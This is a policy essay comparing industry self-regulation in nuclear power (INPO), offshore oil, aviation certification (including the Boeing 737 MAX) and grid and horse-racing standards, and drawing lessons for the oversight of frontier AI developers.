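Confidentiality encourages plant staff to admit mistakes they might hide from an inspector who can fine their employer. It also lets INPO criticise a chief executive bluntly without causing a public scandal. When a lesson applies to other plants, INPO shares it without naming the plant where the problem occurred.

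Because INPO keeps its ratings secret, people who live near a plant can't find out whether it got a poor rating, and researchers can't test whether good ratings predict safe operation. A public interest group spent years in court trying to get INPO reports that the NRC held. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and did not normally publish. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether industry funding compromises it, but the secrecy makes the accusation hard to prove or refute.

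INPO's work counts directly towards a government requirement in one area, staff training. The NRC requires plants to train their staff properly, and a board that INPO supports accredits the training programmes. Panels of five make the accreditation decisions, and Gallier reports that three members of each panel come from outside the nuclear utilities. INPO's own board does not have a majority from outside the utilities.

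### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The best evidence of INPO's power is its part in removing top managers at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. But a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988 includes a dated record of how long INPO failed before the managers were removed. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

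INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive. The plant stayed open, and its rating improved to 4 after another inspection in October 1986.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Peach Bottom's rating of 5 had not triggered a shutdown, although the spill commission describes a 5 as a rating that does. The plant stayed open for about 15 months until the NRC acted.

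INPO had much more influence after the plant was shut. The company blamed the operators and reorganised, but in August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the company's approach to managing nuclear plants had not changed. A panel from other utilities agreed. INPO rated the plant 5 again after a September inspection, and in December it insisted on seeing the company's investigation files, which management had at first refused to share. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC's fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC 1988).

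This history supports a narrower claim than INPO's admirers make. Private criticism from peers achieved little for more than two years, but it worked when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart and its directors could no longer believe management's assurances. The NRC could keep the plant closed but would have found it harder to tell the directors which executives were the problem.

INPO's clearest failure was at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the early warning in 1977. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the highly pressurized cooling water. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and staff had seen the deposits it left but had not fully cleaned them up. INPO's inspections over those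 years did not prevent the damage.

The NRC had not prevented it either. In late 2001 it let the plant delay an inspection of the lid by several weeks, partly because of misleading information from the owner, FirstEnergy. The company later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements. Having both a private and a public inspector adds less protection than it seems to if both rely on what the company tells them.

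INPO warned other plants about the corrosion, and in 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Better principles may help, but issuing them is also a common response when an inspector has missed a physical defect.

### Did INPO make the plants better?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 they ran more than 90% of the time and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output.

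INPO plausibly caused part of this improvement, because it spread good practice quickly among plants that had previously worked alone. But every utility joined, so INPO, like FINRA, has no comparison group. Several other things changed in the same decades. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, companies that ran many reactors bought plants from companies that ran one, and some of the worst plants closed. Competitive power markets later gave many owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. Devanney, who gives INPO much of the credit, thinks part of the rise in the 1980s came from growing demand for electricity. Even INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that the utilities' staff deserve most of the credit.

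High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that postpones an inspection can produce more electricity that year, and Davis-Besse was running while its reactor's lid corroded.

### Reactor start-ups in 2026

INPO's influence depends on universal membership, which new companies have made less certain. Several start-ups plan small reactors with unfamiliar designs, and some hope to own and run them. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit to a system built around much larger plants. Start-ups also worry about revealing their designs, and INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them.

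In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Its membership is a gain for INPO, but TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and needs an NRC licence to operate. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether more reluctant companies will join, particularly those with very small reactors.

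The Energy Department, not the NRC, authorises the pilot reactors. In January, INPO had not decided what role it would play in them, so a start-up could run its first reactor without either an NRC operating licence or INPO membership. If that reactor had an accident, the older utilities would again suffer for something they could not have prevented.

The NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO needs the NRC's power, which the NRC used to close the Peach Bottom plant. The danger is that INPO becomes a reason to weaken the NRC.

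### The copy in offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The government's commission on the spill recommended an industry safety institute modeled on INPO. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and was its main lobbyist. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

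API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011 and kept it inside its own organisation. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes the control this gave the lobbyist. API approves the centre's board members and yearly plans and reviews the centre's publications. In March 2021 the centre had only 18 members, though about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors worked in US waters. Joining was compulsory only for API members that operated offshore.

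The centre also does a different job from INPO. Federal rules require each operator to have a system for managing safety risks and to hire an outside firm to audit it. The centre accredits those audit firms, of which there were five in 2021. It does not send teams of rival companies' engineers to rate each operator in front of the other chief executives. Delimatsis and colleagues add that the rules do not require the auditors to be independent of the operators they audit.

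The federal offshore regulator did little to make up for this. In 2015 it approved the centre as the only accrediting body, but it published almost nothing about the audits until 2020. Its known penalties were mostly for missing or late documents. The audits did become more consistent, and the centre has collected useful information about accidents. But auditors still relied on checklists and found most deficiencies in the same few areas each time.

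Part of the weakness came from the industry. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear utilities, move their rigs and guard their drilling technology. Executives also feared that joint safety work could expose them to antitrust claims. No insurer required membership for good coverage, and the largest companies could bear many losses themselves.

But the government could have increased membership. It owns the offshore oil and sets the terms of every lease, so, as the spill commission pointed out, it could have required companies to join an independent institute before drilling. The differences between oil and nuclear power don't excuse API's control or the small membership, because both were choices.

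### Would peer inspection work for frontier AI?

Four conditions helped INPO: a shared reputation, an insurer with leverage, a strong public regulator and little direct competition for customers. Frontier AI has the first only in part and lacks the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident threatens every plant | Strong after a major spill | Probably only after a catastrophe |
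| Insurer with leverage | NEIL | None comparable | None comparable |
| Strong public regulator | The NRC licenses and closes plants | Controls drilling, but oversees audits weakly | CAISI, which can't block a release |
| Little direct competition | True in 1979, less so now | Companies compete for leases and technology | Companies compete for customers and staff |

A disaster at one AI developer could bring harsh rules for all of them, but after a smaller failure customers can switch to a competitor. Anthropic's rivals kept selling their models while Mythos and Fable were off the market in June 2026. The restriction on OpenAI later that month suggests that developers share some risk of government action, but they are much less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear utilities are. The utilities acted together only after a partial meltdown, and AI developers would be unwise to wait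 for a comparable accident.

Frontier developers have no mutual insurer like NEIL, and an AI insurer would start with less leverage because developers have less to insure unless courts or Congress make them pay for victims' losses. A reactor accident wrecks the owner's expensive plant, whereas a model that helps someone attack a hospital leaves the developer's computers intact.

Congress could create a stronger financial link by adapting Price-Anderson. If each of five developers had to pay up to $2 billion towards a catastrophe that any one of them caused, all five would have a reason to want the least careful one inspected. An insurer could also charge more to a developer that refused inspection or did badly. The insurer wouldn't need a long history of AI disasters to set its prices, since NEIL uses INPO's judgments in an industry where serious accidents are rare. But Congress would have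 to leave each developer with enough liability of its own, or sharing the cost would reward carelessness.

The lack of a regulator is a bigger obstacle. If a developer ignored private criticism, as Philadelphia Electric did, an AI version of INPO would have no equivalent of the NRC to order a shutdown. Confidential ratings would then protect the developer more than the public. Until such a regulator exists, an AI body should publish at least its overall verdicts, even if that makes some companies less candid.

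Competition is the condition that would be hardest to change by law. In 1979 most utilities had local monopolies, so one could lend engineers to another without losing customers. INPO has survived even though many reactors now sell into competitive markets, so peer inspection can work with some competition. But nuclear plants all sell the same electricity, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Google could learn about an unreleased model or the methods used to train it.

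An AI body could use permanent staff for that work and borrow company engineers only to review incident reports and records of completed safety tests. INPO shares lessons anonymously among dozens of plants, but an AI body would still struggle to do the same, because with five developers, the other four would usually guess whose model had failed.

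## Aviation: private technical standards and delegated certification

INPO and the NRC inspect the same reactors separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose oversight of aircraft Anthropic would like to copy for AI, instead relies on private work in two ways when it makes its own decisions. Company and government engineers write technical standards at RTCA, a private non-profit that does not approve aircraft, and the FAA accepts many of these standards as a way of complying with its rules. Separately, the FAA lets some manufacturers' own employees certify parts of their aircraft on its behalf.

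### Who writes and pays for RTCA's standards

RTCA had more than 580 members in 2019 (McVenes, *RTCA Overview*, 2019), including manufacturers, airlines, suppliers, universities, pilot and air traffic controller unions, and government bodies such as NASA and the FAA. More than 2,400 people take part in its 25 technical committees (RTCA, *Committees*).

RTCA's *Options & Fees* lists yearly dues based on members' revenue. But each company has one vote, according to the manufacturers' association GAMA, so Boeing gets no more votes than its smaller suppliers.

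Outsiders have much less say. Anyone can attend a committee's plenary meetings, but only RTCA members can join the committees and shape the standards, and only organisations that do business in aviation can become members. A passengers' group could probably listen to a debate about flight software but not vote on it.

Until 2018 RTCA was also a federal advisory committee. Under its charter (FAA, 2015), FAA officials attended without a vote, and RTCA and the FAA checked each year that the senior committees were balanced. The government let the charter expire in May 2018, and RTCA (2018) announced that it would continue as an independent standards organisation with the FAA still involved. The expiry removed a formal check on who takes part, but the FAA can still refuse to accept what the committees write, which is the more important protection.

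### DO-178C, from committee to aircraft

DO-178C is RTCA's standard for aircraft software. In 2005 RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, began to revise the previous version, which dated from 1992. They finished in December 2011, and the FAA recognised the new version in *Airborne Software Assurance* (July 2013), about eight years after the revision began.

The FAA's later guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying. A company can propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow the standard wherever it applies. EASA, the European regulator, also allows alternatives in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), as long as they are equally safe and EASA approves them. These policies give some protection against what happened to the plastic-pipe maker,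 because a company that loses a committee vote can still propose its method to the agency. Doing so takes a lot of effort, though, because the company has to persuade the agency that an unfamiliar method works.

For example, a program might push an aircraft's nose down when the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The manufacturer first works out the worst outcome if the program malfunctioned. That outcome determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains.

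| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probably a crash | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The developers write detailed requirements, link the code to them and test it. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough here. In the first, all three conditions hold and the nose goes down. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the nose stays where it is. A rule with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so a rule with ten needs at least 11 rather than all 1,024 combinations.

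FAA engineers, or company employees acting for the FAA, review the plans, records and test results. The FAA approves the software only as part of the whole aircraft, when it issues a "type certificate" for the design.

The program in the example could pass all four tests and still be dangerous. The tests show that the nose goes down when the computer calculates that it is too high, but not what happens when the sensor is wrong. DO-178C mainly checks that software meets its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, or the manufacturer has assigned the program too low a level, excellent testing won't make the program safe.

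### How a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA

A federal statute lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency has done this for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their products best.

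The current system dates from 2005. Under its federal rules, eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), a company sets up a unit of qualified employees, and the FAA approves a manual that lists what they may do. The FAA can reserve some findings for itself, and the unit may not issue a certificate until the FAA has made them. The company must protect the unit from interference and conflicting duties. The FAA may inspect the company's work at any time and end the arrangement for any reason.

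The employees answer to the unit's administrator, and the unit answers to an FAA team. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, this team approves the unit's procedures, reviews its work and can limit its authority. But the manufacturer pays the employees and decides on their promotions. The employees depend more on the manufacturer than a credit rating agency depends on any one issuer that pays it for ratings, since an agency that loses one client still has others.

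Manufacturers do most of the certification work. In 2018, four of them approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data that the House committee cites.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS had the same three triggers as the program in the example above, and it relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane to tell whether the nose was too high.

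Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without training their pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, which raised Boeing's share from about a third to 87%. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified several points at which important information stayed inside the company:

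- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. An employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.
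- In 2015 and 2016 employees acting for the FAA asked within Boeing whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the 2016 concerns about repeated activation never reached the FAA.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

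The FAA was partly responsible for its own ignorance of how powerful MCAS had become. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but the information did not reach the colleague who approved the changes. Gates (2021) reported that the agency also relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, and that Boeing did not point out this one.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, federal rules would have forbidden a design in which one failed sensor could cause it. The test pilot's ten-second reaction was therefore evidence that could have changed the design.

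On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In a December analysis, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in the same way six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

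### Pressure on the employees and on the agency

In 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision. But the House committee also found cases in which these employees did not tell the FAA what they knew. Some of these cases broke no FAA rules, because the rules often did not require employees to report such information. Some of the employees had the expertise to spot the flaws that later caused the crashes, but they told Boeing and not the FAA.

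Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators support its main points. DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests that were part of the MAX's return to service.

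In January 2020, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, judging the certification system effective overall. These findings can be reconciled, because delegation can work well for the thousands of familiar parts in an aircraft and still fail for a new system whose dangers only the manufacturer understands.

Boeing's influence also reached the FAA's managers, who sometimes overruled their own experts, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The FAA always had the legal power to decide, but too few people to question most of what Boeing gave it.

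### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA has a say in who may act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a section of the US Code, also requires the agency to continuously try to eliminate or minimise interference with the employees who act on its behalf. *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022) sets out the FAA's procedures for this, which were also meant to let employees talk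 freely to the agency.

The law closed the most obvious gap, but employees still feared retaliation. In a report published by the FAA in February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found, after more than 250 interviews, that employees, including some in the certification unit, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Some said they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing. But that October, DOT OIG (2024) reported that the agency still had trouble handling allegations of undue pressure at Boeing's factories.

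After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane is safe to fly. It took over these final checks for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, which had production faults, in 2022. But MCAS had got through earlier, when Boeing and the FAA approved the design, and Boeing kept its role in design approval. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation of Boeing's certification unit for three years.

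In September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some planes of two models, alternating weekly with government inspectors (FAA, 2025). After eight months, Boeing and the inspectors had reported similar production quality, so the FAA allowed Boeing to issue all the certificates for both models from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. It has since gradually raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026).

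The alternating weeks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, since two sets of inspectors judged similar products. The alternating weeks are reassuring evidence about Boeing's final checks. But the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced, whereas Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results. The comparison also can't show whether Boeing would now be open about a danger in a new design.

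A better sign is the August 2026 approval of the MAX-7, a smaller version. FAA (2026) says its staff did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, crew alerts and other new or critical features. The system should have worked this way the first time, but the review took almost a decade.

### Protected reports and pooled data

After an aircraft is certified and enters service, the FAA learns a lot from mistakes that people report voluntarily. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

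The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to collect the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and publish the reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns about it from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people with another recent violation.

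Airlines have similar programmes, in which a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report. Many also analyse data from their flight recorders. FAA rules prevent the agency from using this data to punish an airline or pilot, except for criminal or deliberate acts, and federal law lets it withhold safety information submitted voluntarily from the public. Since 2007 airlines, manufacturers and the FAA have pooled much of this information in a system run by the non-profit MITRE, with details that would identify a company removed. As with INPO, the public can scrutinise less so that participants will be more candid. But the FAA takes part in the system and can order changes when it sees a danger.

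In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, in roughly 90 million flights. Data sharing probably helped, because it lets airlines fix problems before they cause fatal accidents. But cockpit warning systems, engines and training also improved, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. They also exclude both MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines.

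A low average accident rate can also hide a dangerous new aircraft model. Suppose a new model makes 1% of the roughly 11 million US flights a year, and each of its flights has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, about 90 times the rate in the FAA's figures. The model would average 0.11 fatal accidents a year, so it would have about a 90% chance of having none in its first year.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found more than 15,000 records of planes and helicopters passing close to each other near the airport in a little over three years, including 85 cases in which they came extremely close.

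The FAA may also lack the people to use what it collects. In February 2026 the inspector general found that the agency had too few resources to oversee safety risks in United's maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that inspectors also needed better training to find and use the airline's safety data.

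### Which parts would work for AI?

Aviation's record supports letting industry engineers draft technical methods, provided that a public agency decides whether to accept them and has enough experts to judge. The case for letting a company's employees act as government examiners is much weaker. Delegation failed at Boeing on a new system, and almost every release of a frontier model brings new abilities. A developer's staff could reasonably certify that records are complete, but they should not decide for the government whether a model is too dangerous to release. The developer should have a legal duty to disclose bad results no matter who runs the tests, and its staff should be able to report them directly to the agency.

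AI standards also could not use the test methods that make DO-178C useful, which rely on engineers being able to link a line of flight software to the requirement it fulfils. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "do not help anyone make a pathogen". Testers can only try many requests and check the answers, which is another reason to certify a developer's testing process first, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

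Aircraft also change slowly. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967, and manufacturers could wait eight years for DO-178C, but AI developers could not wait that long for a standard. An AI agency could adopt the FAA's practice of accepting a standard as one way to comply, which would let it keep a short, stable rule and approve better tests as they appeared. This approach requires expert staff, and CAISI has few of them.

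The third thing AI lacks in the US is a public accident investigator like the NTSB. The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes what it finds, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, it faulted Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the problem. Under its planned incident-reporting rules, SAFA could collect companies' own accounts of incidents, but it could not force a company to hand over records that contradicted them. It also could not promise, as the FAA can, that the government would not punish people for honest mistakes they reported.

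## Grid reliability and horse racing: private rules with the force of law

SAFA would start with no legal power, but a voluntary body can gain it later. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote voluntary standards for the power grid for almost 40 years before a federal law made them binding. In 2020, Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the racing authority) binding powers from the start, and judges still disagree about whether a private body may hold all of them.

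### Two blackouts and a law

On November 9, 1965, a badly set relay at a power station in Ontario disconnected a transmission line. The power it had been carrying overloaded other lines, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost electricity, some of them for 13 hours. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, while the U.S. government was considering stricter regulation.

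NERC's members agreed on how to run the grid and relied on peer pressure to make one another comply. Securing compliance this way became harder in the 1990s, when utilities that had cooperated as local monopolies began to compete to sell power. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, NERC concluded that its standards needed legal force and asked Congress for a law. The proposal stalled for years alongside wider energy bills.

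On August 14, 2003, an alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the Ohio company that owned the corroded Davis-Besse reactor, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. Soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no power. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

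An American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards, including one on warning neighbouring systems. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, chose NERC to write and enforce the standards. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but ordered changes to 56 of the 83. All 83 became binding that June.

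The decades of voluntary standards were useful because they gave FERC something to approve less than two years after Congress acted. SAFA could do the same for AI by writing and trying out standards before there is a law. But NERC's members had known since the 1990s that peer pressure was failing, and it still took a disaster to get the law passed.

### How NERC raises money and votes

Companies that deliver electricity to customers pay for NERC in proportion to how much they deliver, regardless of how NERC judges their performance, and pass the cost on to their customers. FERC approves NERC's budget.

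NERC has about a dozen trustees, and all except the chief executive must be independent of the industry. However, a committee of members' representatives elects them, so the industry as a whole has a large say in who judges its members, though no single utility can choose the trustees on its own.

Under NERC's long-standing voting rules, a new standard also needs two-thirds of a weighted vote across ten segments, which include transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. A segment with at least ten voters has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has 0.1 for each voter.

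In an invented ballot with only three segments, the weighting changes the result:

| Segment | Votes in favour | Weight | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 30 of 60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transmission owners | 32 of 40 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Large customers | 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 67 of 105 (64%) | 2.5 | 1.8 (72%) |

The standard passes, although it would have failed a simple count with the same two-thirds threshold. The weighting stops the most numerous kind of company from outvoting everyone else, as the steel producers did at the fire-protection meeting in 1980. But it doesn't put the public in charge, because most segments represent companies that own, operate or trade on the grid, and the segments for customers and officials often have too few voters to carry full weight.

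NERC and its regional partners inspect companies and can now fine them more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. NERC must file every penalty with FERC, which has at least 30 days to step in before the penalty takes effect. FERC can also investigate and fine companies itself. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 cybersecurity violations but did not name the company, which journalists reported was Duke Energy. It is reasonable to keep weaknesses secret when hackers could use them, but withholding the company's name also protects its reputation.

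### Fourteen years to a winter standard

FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it can't write one. This process can be slow, as it was for the rules on preparing power plants for cold weather.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Equipment freezes at power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and millions of people lose power |
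| August 2011 | FERC and NERC staff recommend better winter preparation; NERC follows with voluntary guidance |
| July 2019 | After another freeze in 2018, staff call for a compulsory standard |
| February 2021 | More than 4.5 million people in Texas lose power in a winter storm, and the state counts 246 deaths |
| August 2021 | FERC approves a first standard, to take effect in April 2023 |
| February 2023 | FERC approves a stricter standard but orders NERC to fix it |
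| June 2024 | FERC approves the revised version and orders more fixes |
| September 2025 | FERC approves the third version |

In December 2022, before even the first standard took effect, another storm knocked out many power plants and forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers. FERC objected mainly that the stricter standard let plant owners excuse themselves from upgrades on vague technical or commercial grounds and gave them years to comply. A regulator that could edit the text might have fixed this in one step, but FERC had to send the draft back to a process in which the plant owners had votes.

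NERC can move much faster under a deadline. Gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in April 2013. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC delivered it in 77. FERC approved it that November. The subject was narrower than winter preparation, but the deadline clearly helped.

The 2005 law lets FERC act against NERC for disobeying an order, so Thomas slightly overstates the limit in writing that FERC can't impose consequences when NERC responds inadequately. But a weak proposal is not plain disobedience, and FERC usually answers one with another order. In 2010 FERC objected that NERC's members could vote down a standard FERC had demanded. NERC then adopted a procedure that lets its trustees get around a failed ballot, and they invoked it in 2024 over rules for solar, wind and battery plants. In 2025 NERC set up a task force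 to speed up its whole standards process.

For AI, the deadline for writing a standard matters more than the vote on it. Even the eight months between FERC's order for a physical security standard and its approval of that standard would be a long time.

### A national regulator for horse racing

More than 400 Thoroughbreds died of racing-related injuries in the United States in 2019, a much higher rate than in Europe or Asia, according to SCOTUSblog. At the time, state commissions regulated the sport, each with its own rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a single private non-profit the job of writing and enforcing national rules on drugs and racetrack safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The non-profit's board has five members from outside the industry and four from inside. The safety rules took effect in July 2022 and the drug rules in May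 2023.

*FTC approves 2026 HISA budget* (Daily Racing Form, 2026) reported that the racing authority planned to spend $78.4 million in 2026 and gets nearly all its income from charges on the industry. The authority submitted its budget in September 2025, but the FTC did not approve it until three and a half months into 2026, at least partly because of government shutdowns. An industry levy therefore doesn't fully protect a private body from trouble in Congress if a federal agency has to approve its spending.

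The authority also ran into trouble over how it divided the bill, at first charging more where prize money was higher. Suppose two states each have 1,000 starts (one horse running in one race) and share a bill of $400,000, but one offers three times as much prize money. Dividing the bill by prize money alone, that state would pay $300,000 and the other $100,000. Dividing it by starts, each would pay $200,000. The operators of the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes sued, and in April 2026 a federal court ruled the prize-money method arbitrary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026). The authority has since switched to charging by starts.

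Frontier developers could have the same dispute over whether to divide a levy by revenue, computing power or the number of models tested. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by putting the formula in the statute, because courts defer far more to a law than to a method an agency has approved.

Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, kept pressing the authority in September by asking the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and control of its technology (Tupikova 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). Such complaints can be justified, but they also show that a large payer that can't withhold its money can still sue over the fee and ask the supervisor to investigate the regulator.

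### Fewer deaths, with several possible causes

The racing authority reported 1.23 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2023 at the tracks under its rules, and 0.90 in 2024. The rates at other American Thoroughbred tracks in those years were 1.63 and 1.76. The authority's 2024 rate amounts to fewer than 200 deaths. A total of that size typically varies by 7 or 8% from year to year by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain the 27% fall.

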